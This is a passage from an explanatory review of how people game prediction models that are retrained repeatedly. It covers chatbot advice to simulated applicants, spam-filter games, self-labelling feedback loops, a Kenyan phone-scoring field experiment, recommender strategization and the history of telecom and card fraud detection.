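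*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) tests whether the bank can still tell how uncertain its predictions are. It uses models that predict a range instead of a single value, with the width set so that the range should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. When the width was set on data collected before anyone gamed the model, this coverage rate fell well below 90 per cent as gaming increased. Retraining and setting the width on fresh data kept coverage much closer to its target, but made the ranges noticeably wider and therefore less informative. Someone who tracked only coverage would miss this loss and conclude that retraining had solved the problem.

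### Language models as advisers

Applicants can now ask a chatbot how to improve their chances. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether the advice resembles the best responses that theorists assume. They created 1,000 simulated applicants in each of five settings (hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance). They then asked three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, how each applicant should divide their effort among the features they could change. The chatbots did not have access to the scoring model.

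In the loan setting, a unit of effort changed the number of open credit lines four times as much as it changed monthly income. Opening credit lines was gaming, while a higher income made people more likely to repay. If the lender gave both features the same weight, the theoretical applicant would put four times as much effort into credit lines as into income, and so change them sixteen times as much. The chatbots tended to spread effort more evenly and to vary their advice more from person to person.

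In most settings, the advice still raised scores and true qualifications on average by about as much as the theory predicted, and sometimes by more. GPT-5 beat the theoretical response in two of the five settings. The average allocations matched more closely when there were fewer features to choose from. In the income and law school settings, every changeable feature affected the true label, so gaming was impossible and the test could not show whether chatbots encourage it.

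Xie and colleagues conclude that the standard model is still a reasonable stand-in for people who follow a chatbot's advice. That may be true for averages over one round, but it is less clear when the bank retrains its model, because a bank can correct more easily for one shift that everyone makes equally than for many different shifts. The experiment compares responses to a fixed policy, and its simulated applicants follow the advice exactly, which real applicants might not do.

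### A simulated spammer against a filter

The credit simulations mostly use gradual responses. Spam filtering is an all-or-nothing version of the problem, since a message either gets through or doesn't. In an early study, *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. These filters, common at the time, add up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The simulated spammer finds the easiest way to change a message so that it gets past the filter, and the filter is then adjusted on the assumption that the spammer has made those changes. In tests on email, the adjusted filter greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

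A full retraining loop continues past the filter's first update, because the spammer can respond again. A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a filter gives higher scores to messages that look more like spam. It scores 100 legitimate messages, ten at each whole number from −9 to 0, and 100 spam messages, twenty at each whole number from 1 to 5. Each innocent word that spammers add to a message lowers its score by 1. They add at most three, and none if three would still leave the message blocked. After each response by the spammers, the filter's operator picks the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the latest mail.

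| Filter blocks scores of | Errors on the latest mail | Errors after spammers respond | Innocent words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0% | 30% | 120 |
| 0 or more | 5% | 25% | 100 |
| −1 or more | 10% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 or more | 10% | 30% | 120 |

In the first round, spam with scores of 1, 2 and 3 gets through by coming down to 0. The operator starts blocking messages at 0, which also blocks ten legitimate ones, and spammers with scores of 1 and 2 add more words to reach −1. By the third round, only the twenty spam messages that started at 1 can still get through, by coming down to −2. Blocking them too would mean losing 30 legitimate messages. No cut-off does better on the latest mail than the original one, which lets those twenty through but blocks no legitimate messages. The operator returns to it, the old one-word trick works again, and the cycle repeats.

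An operator who anticipated the spammers would block every message scoring −2 or above and leave the cut-off there. The filter would then block 30 legitimate messages and get 15 per cent of decisions wrong, compared with an average of 25 per cent over the cycle. Spammers would add no words, because they would not be willing to add enough to get through. But if the operator later retrained on this undisguised mail, the original cut-off would appear to make no errors, and deploying it would start the cycle again.

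The error rate also depends heavily on when it is measured. A test would give 5 per cent just after retraining in the second round, but 25 per cent after the spammers had responded. A study that reports only the filter's performance just after retraining can therefore make the defence look much better than it is.

### Testing on mail from a later period

Recorded data can supply real responses if the researcher keeps it in chronological order. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) trained filters on older email and tested them on later messages. By then, spammers had changed their messages in ways that nobody had programmed.

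Brückner and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the sender and the filter each have their own objective. These objectives need not be exactly opposed, because a spammer also wants the message to remain readable and persuasive. The team worked out when such a game has a single Nash equilibrium, and used the filters from that equilibrium. On later mail, these filters generally performed better than filters trained as if the mail would not change.

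The test is good evidence that anticipating an adversary helps a filter last longer between retrainings. But it can't show how spammers would have responded to the filter, because they never faced it. The later messages in the archive reflect the filters in use at the time and changes in products, languages and senders. Replaying an archive with a new filter in each period has the same limitation, because the spam stays the same however well each filter performs.

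### Models that label their own training data

In the simulations described so far, the institution receives correct labels after every round. Real institutions often have to wait for labels, as lenders do to see whether borrowers default, and labels are often missing from fraud data. A common shortcut is to train the next model on labels that the current model assigns to new cases.

In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) found that people become increasingly likely to be accepted as the model is retrained, while the share who are truly qualified can fall. They used proofs and experiments on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data.

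The earlier licensing test, in which anyone can fake up to 0.2 points, shows how a model retrained on its own labels can accept more and more unqualified applicants. With a pass mark of 0.5, unqualified applicants with true scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 fake their way to the mark, and the model labels them qualified. The new records therefore contain "qualified" applicants at 0.5 or above, "unqualified" applicants below 0.3, and nobody in between. A training program that puts the boundary in the middle of this gap lowers the pass mark to about 0.4, and the process repeats.

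| Round | Pass mark | Applicants who pass | Errors according to the model's labels | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Retraining on true labels raised the pass mark to 0.6 and cut the errors to 10 per cent. When the model is retrained on its own labels instead, it ends up passing everyone, and the licensing body's records show perfect accuracy in every round. Half the applicants are still qualified in this example, but in practice the share could fall, because people who would have studied for a harder test no longer need to.

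A few expert labels may not be enough to stop the mark from falling. Suppose experts check a random 5 per cent of applicants each round, and the body mixes their labels with the model's. In the first round, nearly everyone at exactly 0.5 is unqualified, but 95 per cent of them still have the model's label of "qualified". A program that minimizes total errors will therefore treat them all as qualified, and the mark will fall as before. The body would do better to fit the mark to the expert labels alone, or at least to give them much more weight.

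Small amounts of human labelling can help more when the problem is a gradual drift in an average. Suppose each new model adds one percentage point to the difference between two groups in its training labels. If each model trains only on the previous model's labels, the exaggeration grows by a point every round. If accurate human labels make up 10 per cent of each round's data, the exaggeration in the training labels levels off at 9 points, and if they make up half, it levels off at 1. Even a small human share prevents unlimited growth, although the labels may still be far from the truth.

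Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied how biases drift when one model's outputs become training data for later models. The experiments in *Data Feedback Loops* covered image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and language generation, but did not include strategic users. Biases grew less when a model's outputs resembled random draws from its training data.

Suppose 70 per cent of a certain type of applicant repay their loans, and the model can't predict which ones. If it gives each applicant the more likely label, it will label them all "repays", and the next model will learn that this type never defaults. If it instead draws each label at random, with a 70 per cent chance of "repays", the next model will still learn the correct rate. The random labels are wrong for 42 per cent of these applicants, compared with 30 per cent if the model always assigns the more likely label.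 A lender that checked labels one by one would probably prefer the second method, even though the next model would then learn the wrong repayment rate.

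## Experiments with people who can respond to the model

A field experiment in Nairobi came close to doing what the simulations could not, by giving real people many different scoring rules and recording how they responded to each. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid Kenyan smartphone owners according to what an algorithm inferred about them from their phone use. They measured how hard it was to fake each kind of phone use, then tested whether a rule that accounted for this difficulty made better decisions.

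### An app that pays people for looking rich

Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by looking at how applicants use their phones. At the time of the study, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people for appearing to have traits such as a high income. They recruited 1,557 adults, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels.

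Most of the traits came from a survey that participants took when they enrolled, and the rest came from their first week of phone use. Later phone use could not change these labels, so every response to the payments was gaming.

Each week the app set participants a new task. In control weeks they had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, and the researchers varied the rate at random. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) In the last eight weeks the app used complete scoring rules. For example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses that you are a high income earner".

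The researchers also gave participants some coaching, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). They used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, and discussed these methods with everyone who enrolled. They wanted to approximate what borrowers would work out for themselves over a longer period.

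### Turning responses into costs

Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by an amount *Δ* costs a person *½cΔ²*, where *c* is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays *β* for each unit, the person's best response is to change the behaviour by *β/c*, the point at which one more unit would cost as much as it earns. The researchers set *β* and observed the change, so they could estimate *c*.

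For outgoing texts, *c* was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* was 0.48, so one cent per call would lead to only about two more calls a week. Incoming calls were even harder to change, since someone else has to make them. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th.

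Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely, so they left them out of the scoring rules.

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the average of *(y − α − βx)²*, where *y* is the payment a person should get, *α* is a constant and *x* is their phone use when nobody is paying them to change it. The new method, which Björkegren and colleagues call strategy-robust, instead minimizes the average of *(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²*. The extra term, *γβ/c*, is how much the rule will change the phone use of a person with gaming ability *γ*.

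Gaming raises this person's score by *γβ²/c*. As with Frankel and Kartik's search engine, the damage comes from differences in people's ability to game. Because *β* is squared, halving the weight on a behaviour cuts the resulting differences in score to a quarter, so the method can improve a lot by shrinking the weights on behaviours that are easy to fake.

The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, and paid a little for incoming texts. The cost-aware rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

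By our calculation from the estimated costs, a typical participant would spend about 2.7 cents' worth of effort a week gaming the ordinary income rule and 0.6 cents' worth gaming the cost-aware rule. In the licensing test, anticipating the faking saved no effort overall because the licensing body could only raise or lower one pass mark, whereas the phone rule could rely on behaviours that were harder to fake.

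### What disclosure did to the two rules

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a cost-aware rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. The disclosed group saw the formula in plain language and got a calculator showing what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour. No rule used more than three features.

The table gives average results for eight traits. The error is the typical gap (the root mean square) between what a rule paid and what the researchers would have paid if they had known the trait.

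| | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, when nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, actual | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the cost-aware rule at the time of disclosure would have limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. Among disclosed rules, the cost-aware ones had 11 per cent less error than the ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance.

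Some participants had also supplied the data on costs, which might have made the cost-aware rules look better than they were. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the comparison without people who had earlier been paid to change the behaviours in the rule they faced, and found a similar gap. However, they had chosen the traits partly because the two methods produced clearly different rules for them, so the cost-aware rules would probably have a smaller advantage for a trait picked at random.

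The rules were also poor predictors. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. For intelligence, the right payment was $10 for people who scored above the median on a puzzle test and nothing for everyone else. Even if nobody gamed it, the ordinary rule's expected error was $4.97, barely better than the $5 error from paying everyone $5. A useful credit score contains much more information than these rules, so gaming could do more damage to it.

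Few lenders could run an experiment like this to measure costs. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. Even so, an income rule based on them had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. A rough idea of which features are easy to fake may often be enough.

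### Real responses and best responses

When people responded to disclosure, the ordinary rule's error rose much less than the theory predicted. Based on the estimated costs, the error should have risen by $4.12 from its level in control weeks, but it rose by $0.98. The prediction for the cost-aware rule was much closer to the actual result.

We can make the same comparison for individual behaviours by dividing each payment in the ordinary income rule by the estimated cost. The measured changes are averages for people given the income task, with standard errors in brackets.

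| Behaviour | Payment per unit | Predicted weekly change | Change, rule disclosed | Change, rule hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 cents | +1.3 | +13.7 (12.9) | −4.7 (8.3) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 cents | −11.3 | −17.5 (11.0) | +12.5 (13.4) |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 cents | +1.8 | −6.5 (18.8) | +17.4 (22.1) |

When people knew the rule, they changed their calls and outgoing texts in the direction it rewarded, but the estimates are too noisy to distinguish the predicted responses from no response.

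When the rule was hidden, people who tried to look rich made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, which would have lowered their pay. The income figures are too noisy to prove much alone, but the pattern was similar across all the traits. About 61 per cent of the estimated changes went against the rule when it was hidden, and about 75 per cent went in the rewarded direction when it was disclosed. Ghalme and colleagues' simulated borrowers sometimes made the same kind of mistake when they had to infer a lender's rule from their contacts' results.

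Secrecy protected the ordinary rule fairly well here, since its error was only 12 cents higher than in control weeks. But the researchers never tested a hidden rule for a trait on participants who had already seen a disclosed rule for that trait, and the tests of hidden rules lasted only a few weeks. Borrowers who deal with the same lender for years have far more time to share what they learn with each other.

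The estimated "cost" of changing a behaviour reflects everything that keeps people from changing it, even not having thought of a good trick. One American respondent noticed that some payments in the survey looked easy to exploit. If calls cost 4 cents a minute and the app paid 2 cents a second, two friends could make money by leaving a call open all day. In the experiment, the average length of people's calls barely responded to payment, so the researchers estimated a cost in the millions. That estimate could become worthless as soon as a trick like this was widely known.

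The people who learn such tricks first may also differ greatly from the average participant. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying which loans a lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. They then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. An experiment that pays ordinary phone users a few dollars a week can estimate how a population responds on average, but it is unlikely to include anyone this determined.

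### Listeners who train their recommender

Borrowers and the Kenyan participants gained when the model made certain mistakes. Users of a music service usually want its model to be right about them, but they may still change their behaviour to influence it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 750 people and a custom-built music player in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

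The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end of the study, and told the rest only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned what people liked. The songs did not depend on what participants did, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they believed about the algorithm.

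People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. The two groups' listening times also varied differently from song to song. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which is hard to explain if participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues found these effects even among older participants, whom one might expect to be less aware of algorithms.

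In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on the platforms they normally used. Some ignored songs they liked so that the service wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Others browsed in a private window or kept separate accounts for different moods.

The guarantees of Dong and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues may not apply here, because they assume that people care only about the current round. A listener who skips a favourite song is giving up something now for better recommendations later. The theoretical model in Cen and colleagues allows for this trade-off, because its strategic users choose the behaviour that maximizes their enjoyment over all remaining rounds, given how they think the algorithm works.

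It also means the same action can carry different information under different algorithms. Suppose users of a service that learns from listening time press "like" on 10 songs in every 100, all of them favourites. The service then announces that it will learn from likes instead, and users start liking 19 songs in every 100. A model trained on the old data will treat all 19 as favourites. A retrained model can correct this by treating each like as weaker evidence. The loop could then settle, unless users notice that their likes count for less and start pressing the button even more.

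### Guessing what an AI wants

Job applicants often know that software will assess them but know nothing about how it works. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied how this knowledge alone affects behavior. Their evidence comes from twelve studies with over 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). People who expected an AI to assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, attributes this to a belief that AI values analytical qualities most. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) links that belief to a common assumption that machines process facts rationally and lack intuition and emotional intelligence.

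These applicants were responding to an idea about AI in general. If an employer retrained its model to give more weight to intuition, applicants who did not know about the change would keep presenting themselves as analytical. The sensitivity in the contraction theorem would be close to zero, because applicants would alter their data in the same way whichever model the employer used. The first retraining would adjust the model to the new behaviour, and the next would change almost nothing.

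The model in such a loop soon stops changing, but applicants keep making the effort to seem analytical, and the employer still misses whatever it could have learned from their usual behaviour. The model might also remain stable only while applicants know so little about it. If they found out that it rewarded intuition, their behaviour would start to depend on its weights, and each retraining could then change their behaviour again.

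### From one response to a loop

None of these experiments retrained a model on people's responses and then let the same people respond to the new version. They measured only parts of the distribution map. To draw conclusions from them about whether repeated retraining settles, a researcher has to assume that people will respond the same way in later rounds.

Björkegren and colleagues made that assumption and simulated the rest of the loop. They started with the ordinary rules for income and intelligence, used the measured costs to predict how participants would respond, retrained on the predicted behaviour, and repeated the process. After about four rounds, the retrained rules performed nearly as well as the cost-aware ones, but then they got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the error eventually rose above its level before any retraining.

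Forecasts like this also depend on how precisely the experiment measured people's responses. Outgoing texts had the largest response of the behaviours that Björkegren and colleagues report in detail, at 24.5 extra texts a week for each cent of payment. The standard error was 16.1, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 56. If the true response is twice the estimate, a loop with an estimated contraction factor of 0.6 has a true factor of 1.2, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle.

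The Kenyan study could have been extended to test retraining directly. The researchers already knew everyone's traits, so they could have fitted a new rule every week, whereas a lender has to wait for labels. Eight weeks would have allowed seven retrainings, enough to come very close to a stable rule if the contraction factor is 0.5, though with a factor of 0.9 almost half the original distance to that rule would remain.

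Such an experiment would also need a second group that faced the same rule every week. People may get better at gaming a rule through practice, and without this comparison a researcher could mistake that improvement for an effect of retraining. In the actual experiment the tasks changed from week to week, so participants had little chance to practise against any one rule.

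## Fraud detection: three decades of records

Phone companies and banks have been retraining models to catch fraudsters since at least the 1990s. No experiment has kept people facing a retrained model for years with serious money at stake. The companies' records show how much fraudsters stole and which tricks came and went, but they rarely show when a company retrained its models, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise or fall in fraud.

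### Cloned phones

In the 1990s, American mobile phones identified themselves by broadcasting two numbers without encryption. Anyone with fairly cheap equipment could pick up the numbers and program them into a second phone, and the phone company would then bill the first phone's owner for calls made on both. This was called cloning. *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1996) cites an industry association's report that stolen pairs of numbers sold for $5 to $50 on the streets of big American cities.

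In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) describe DC-1, a three-stage system they built at the phone company NYNEX to learn the signs of cloning from call records.

1. A program compares the fraudulent calls on each cloned account with the owner's own calls and looks for rules that separate them. On one account, for instance, a call from the Bronx at night might have an 89 per cent chance of being fraudulent. DC-1 keeps the rules that turn up on many accounts.
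2. For each rule, DC-1 measures how much each customer normally makes such calls, using 30 days without fraud. If a customer averages five minutes a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes is five standard deviations above normal. The same 15 minutes would mean little for someone who lives there and often phones at night.
3. A simple classifier learns how much weight to give each of these measures, and raises an alarm when the weighted total is high enough.

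The data came from four months of calls in the New York area. The first stage produced 3,630 rules that held on at least two accounts, and the final detector used eleven measures. The best single measure was whether evening calls suddenly appeared on an account that didn't normally have them.

Fawcett and Provost tested the detector on 5,000 days of customers' calls, a fifth of which contained fraud. They set the cost of a false alarm at $5, to cover an analyst's time, and the cost of missed fraud at 40 cents a minute.

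| Detector | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Calls that overlap, or are too far apart for one person | 82% | $17,578 |
| Sudden high usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen methods that experts built by hand | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the thirteen methods together | 92% | $5,078 |

In the 1996 paper, DC-1 was less accurate than the hand-built methods, at 91 per cent against 94. Fawcett and Provost later discovered that experts had developed some of those methods on data that included some of the test accounts. When they kept the two sets apart, DC-1 did better than the hand-built methods. A small leak of test data had reversed the ranking, which is a reason to be cautious about any company's report on its own detector.

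DC-1's main advantage was that a company could refit it quickly. The hand-built methods took several person-months to develop, while DC-1 took several hours of computing. To test the value of refitting, Fawcett and Provost varied the share of days with fraud from 25 per cent down to 1 per cent. A version that reset its alarm threshold for each level always cost less than a fixed one, and the gap widened as the fraud level moved away from the original 20 per cent. But the fraudsters in this test did not change how they made calls, so it does not show whether refitting keeps up with people who are trying to avoid detection.

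Phone companies also had defences against cloning other than detection. They had tried asking customers for a PIN before each call, but phones broadcast the PIN unencrypted too, and fraudsters with better equipment could intercept it. A stronger method, authentication, used a secret key to prove that a phone was genuine, which made the broadcast numbers useless on their own. In 1997, Fawcett and Provost reported a prediction that authentication would eventually eliminate cloning. They expected companies to rely on detection in the meantime, because about 30 million American phones could not use authentication.

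In 2009, researchers at AT&T listed seven common kinds of phone fraud, and cloning was not among them. This fits the prediction, but the list does not measure losses or show whether cloning declined because of authentication, better detection or cheaper calls. Authentication is the most likely cause, because it removed the flaw that made cloning possible, whereas a detector could only limit how long each cloned phone kept working.

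### AT&T's experience

That list comes from *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history of AT&T's fraud detection by three of the company's own statisticians. The paper doesn't report losses over time, so it is more useful for following tactics than for judging how well AT&T's defences worked.

AT&T's early systems raised an alert when, for example, calls from one phone to a particular country exceeded a fixed limit within an hour. Fraudsters could work out the limit by noticing when AT&T cut them off. They might also keep their calls short at first and lengthen them after a period without trouble. Drawing on their work at Lucent and Bell Labs, Cahill, Lambert and colleagues also report in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* that sophisticated fraudsters expected limits and kept their activity on any one account below them.

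AT&T responded by setting separate limits for each hour, weekday and country. One system ended up with about 30,000 limits, which were hard to manage and were still the same for a corner shop and a large company.

In 1995, AT&T's researchers began to replace these limits with a profile of each phone number, which recorded details such as the usual length, timing and destination of its calls. The system compared every new call with the customer's profile and with a profile of typical fraud. If the call looked more like fraud, the system raised the number's fraud score. Otherwise, it updated the customer's profile with the formula *new value = θ × (latest call) + (1 − θ) × (old value)*. If the average call lasts 4 minutes and *θ* is 0.1, a 14-minute call raises the average to 5 minutes.

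This amounts to retraining the system after every call on labels it assigns itself. It has the same weakness as the licensing body that retrained on its own model's decisions. Fraudulent calls that pass as normal become part of the customer's profile, so a patient fraudster could in principle lengthen calls a little at a time, and the profile would adjust to match. AT&T had two outside checks. Analysts investigated the alerts and reported what they found, and millions of customers read their bills and complained about calls they hadn't made.

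In 1998, AT&T introduced a new system that combined many small detectors, most of them each designed to catch one kind of fraud. When a new trick appeared, the team wrote a new detector, which could be tested and running in as little as 45 minutes. Becker and colleagues found that more sophisticated models were often not worth the extra time and complexity. The theoretical models described earlier give people a fixed list of tactics, but the people defrauding AT&T kept finding new ones, so the number of detectors kept growing.

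Some of the most useful detectors relied on behaviour that is hard to change. Owners of adult chat lines would set up a toll-free number in the name of a flower shop, leave the bill unpaid, and start again under another false name. But their customers followed them to each new number, so AT&T could recognize a new line by who was calling it. Similarly, a customer cut off for not paying could sign up under a new name, but would still phone the same friends and family. The Kenyan experiment also found that a scoring rule holds up better when it relies on features that are hard to fake.

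Becker and colleagues write that when one company gets better at stopping fraud, the fraud tends to move to its competitors. American callers could choose a different long-distance carrier for each call by dialling a prefix, so a fraudster blocked by one carrier could switch at once. Fawcett and Provost likewise expected DC-1 to send fraudsters in search of "easier prey". A company's own records would show the same fall in fraud whether the fraudsters had given up or gone elsewhere.

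### Labels that arrive late, wrong or never

Many of the labels in a fraud model's training data are wrong or missing when a company retrains it.

Labels arrive late because victims have to notice the fraud first. A phone customer might not see cloned calls until the monthly bill, and until then the company's records list those calls as legitimate. Suppose 1,000 bank payments fit the pattern of a new trick and 100 of them are fraudulent, but victims have reported only 25 by the time the bank retrains its model. The true share of fraud is 10 per cent, but the share in the records is 2.5 per cent. If the bank blocks only payments with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, it will keep letting payments like these through.

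Fawcett and Provost dealt with this by waiting two weeks before they extracted their data. Waiting corrects many of the labels, but it also leaves the latest two weeks of tricks out of the training data. Retraining more often does not remove the delay. A bank that retrains every night on month-old labels still reacts to new tricks about a month late, so in Zrnic and colleagues' terms it may be the slower side of the contest.

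Some scams take much longer to discover. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realize they were defrauded. A model trained on those cases learns how scammers worked years ago.

Recording fraud can also create false patterns. NYNEX's customers usually agreed with a representative on a range of dates when the fraud took place, and the company credited most of the calls in that range. If they disagreed, the representative usually gave way, so some legitimate calls were labeled as fraud. Crediting a call also sometimes overwrote part of its record, for example by changing the location to zero. DC-1's rule learner identified these values as very strong signs of fraud. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed the affected records. A company that retrained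 automatically could easily have missed them, and the faulty model would have scored very well when tested on similar records.

NYNEX let suspicious calls go through, so customers could later say which ones were not theirs. When a bank blocks a payment, however, there is no loss for a victim to report. Suppose a bank blocks every late-night payment over £500 to a new payee. It blocks 1,000 of these in a month, and 600 are in fact fraudulent. The bank has at least three ways to handle the blocked payments when it retrains its model.

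- It can label them all as fraud. The records will then show a fraud rate of 100 per cent, even after the fraudsters have moved to another trick and only honest customers are still being blocked.
- It can leave them out. The new model will find no fraud among late-night payments and may stop blocking them. Fraudsters return, victims complain a month later, and the next model starts blocking again. This cycle comes entirely from how the bank keeps its records.
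- It can let a random 5 per cent through and count each of these payments twenty times. Of the 50 it lets through, about 30 will be fraudulent, which gives roughly the right rate. The bank has to accept those 30 thefts, though, and the estimate is rough, because chance alone could easily make the number anything from 23 to 37.

Banks can also ask the customer whether a payment is genuine. That works well for a stolen card, since the real owner knows nothing about the payment. It fails when a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will confirm it.

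### Chip cards and the move online

*Displacement* occurs when fraud moves from a channel with better defences to one without them. The usual example is the arrival of chip cards. A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. But chips do not protect a customer who types a card number into a website. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, writes that online card fraud rose significantly in many countries immediately after they adopted chips in the 2000s.

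The United States adopted chips late, which allows a test of this explanation. In October 2015, the card networks made shops liable for fraud if they could not accept a customer's chip card. By 2022, nearly 90 per cent of in-person debit card spending used a chip, up from less than 5 per cent in 2015.

Hayashi measures fraud in *basis points*, or hundredths of one per cent of transaction value. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the fraud rate for remote debit card payments, which are mostly online, rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It then kept rising without a jump, by less than 2 basis points in the next two years and slightly more than 2 in the two after that.

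This is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because fraudsters could still cheat in American shops after chips were introduced, and so had little reason to move online. In a companion briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi reports that the rate of counterfeit fraud on the same networks fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021. Criminals could copy a magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the shop's terminal would read the stripe instead. Many American chip cards also worked without a PIN, so a thief could use a stolen card as it was. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on these networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

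Hayashi also suggests that American companies were better prepared. When other countries adopted chips in the early 2000s, online shopping may have been too small to justify much investment in preventing online fraud. By 2015 it was large enough that American banks and shops already had several tools for doing so. If that is right, fraudsters who tried to move online in the United States would have found it harder than those in other countries had.

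A second group of American networks, which grew out of cash machines, traditionally requires a PIN. Counterfeit fraud on these networks fell from 4.4 basis points in 2017 to 1.7 in 2021. Their remote fraud rate also fell between 2017 and 2019, when the movement of fraud from shops to the internet should have raised it. However, fraudsters who can no longer copy these cards for use in shops can use cards from any network online, so the figures for one group of networks cannot show where they went.

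Fraud can also grow substantially while the fraud rate stays steady. From 2011 to 2021, remote debit card spending on Visa- and Mastercard-type networks grew from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion, and the fraud rate rose from about 14 basis points to nearly 20. If those rates apply to all of this spending, annual fraud grew from about $0.5 billion to about $3.5 billion. Displaced fraudsters could account for some of that growth without causing a jump in the rate, because honest customers were also moving online.

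Online fraud rates in Australia and France rose at first, stayed above 20 basis points until around the end of the 2010s, and then fell below that level. Hayashi attributes the decline to a combination of stronger identity checks on customers, substitute card numbers that are useless to thieves, machine-learning models of risk, and real-time transaction monitoring.

In February 2026, Hayashi published rates for 2023 in a further briefing for the Kansas City Fed.

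| Fraud in 2023, in basis points | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| US debit cards, Visa and Mastercard type | 14.2 | More than 19.2 |
| US debit cards, PIN type | 5.1 | More than 19.2 |
| Australia, all cards | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| European Economic Area, all cards | 0.7 | 10.3 |

The low rates of in-person fraud in Europe and Australia show how much further those places had gone than the United States in preventing it. The American experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when chips work as intended.

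The remote fraud rate on the PIN networks had been lower than the rate on the larger networks for years, but it jumped by more than 10 basis points between 2021 and 2023. A 2022 rule change stopped banks from limiting the use of these networks for remote payments. The new payments may have been riskier than the old ones, though Hayashi does not test this. The networks handled only 5 per cent of remote debit spending in 2023, so the jump had little effect on the national total.

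Who pays for fraud also affects the incentive to prevent it. On the larger networks, the banks that issue cards lost a steady 4 basis points or so to remote fraud from 2011 to 2021. Shops' losses rose from 10 basis points to 15 by 2019, then fell to 13.4 in 2021. A card issuer that looked only at its own losses would have seen little change over the decade, and would have had less reason than the shops to improve its defences.

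### Europe: from stolen cards to persuaded customers

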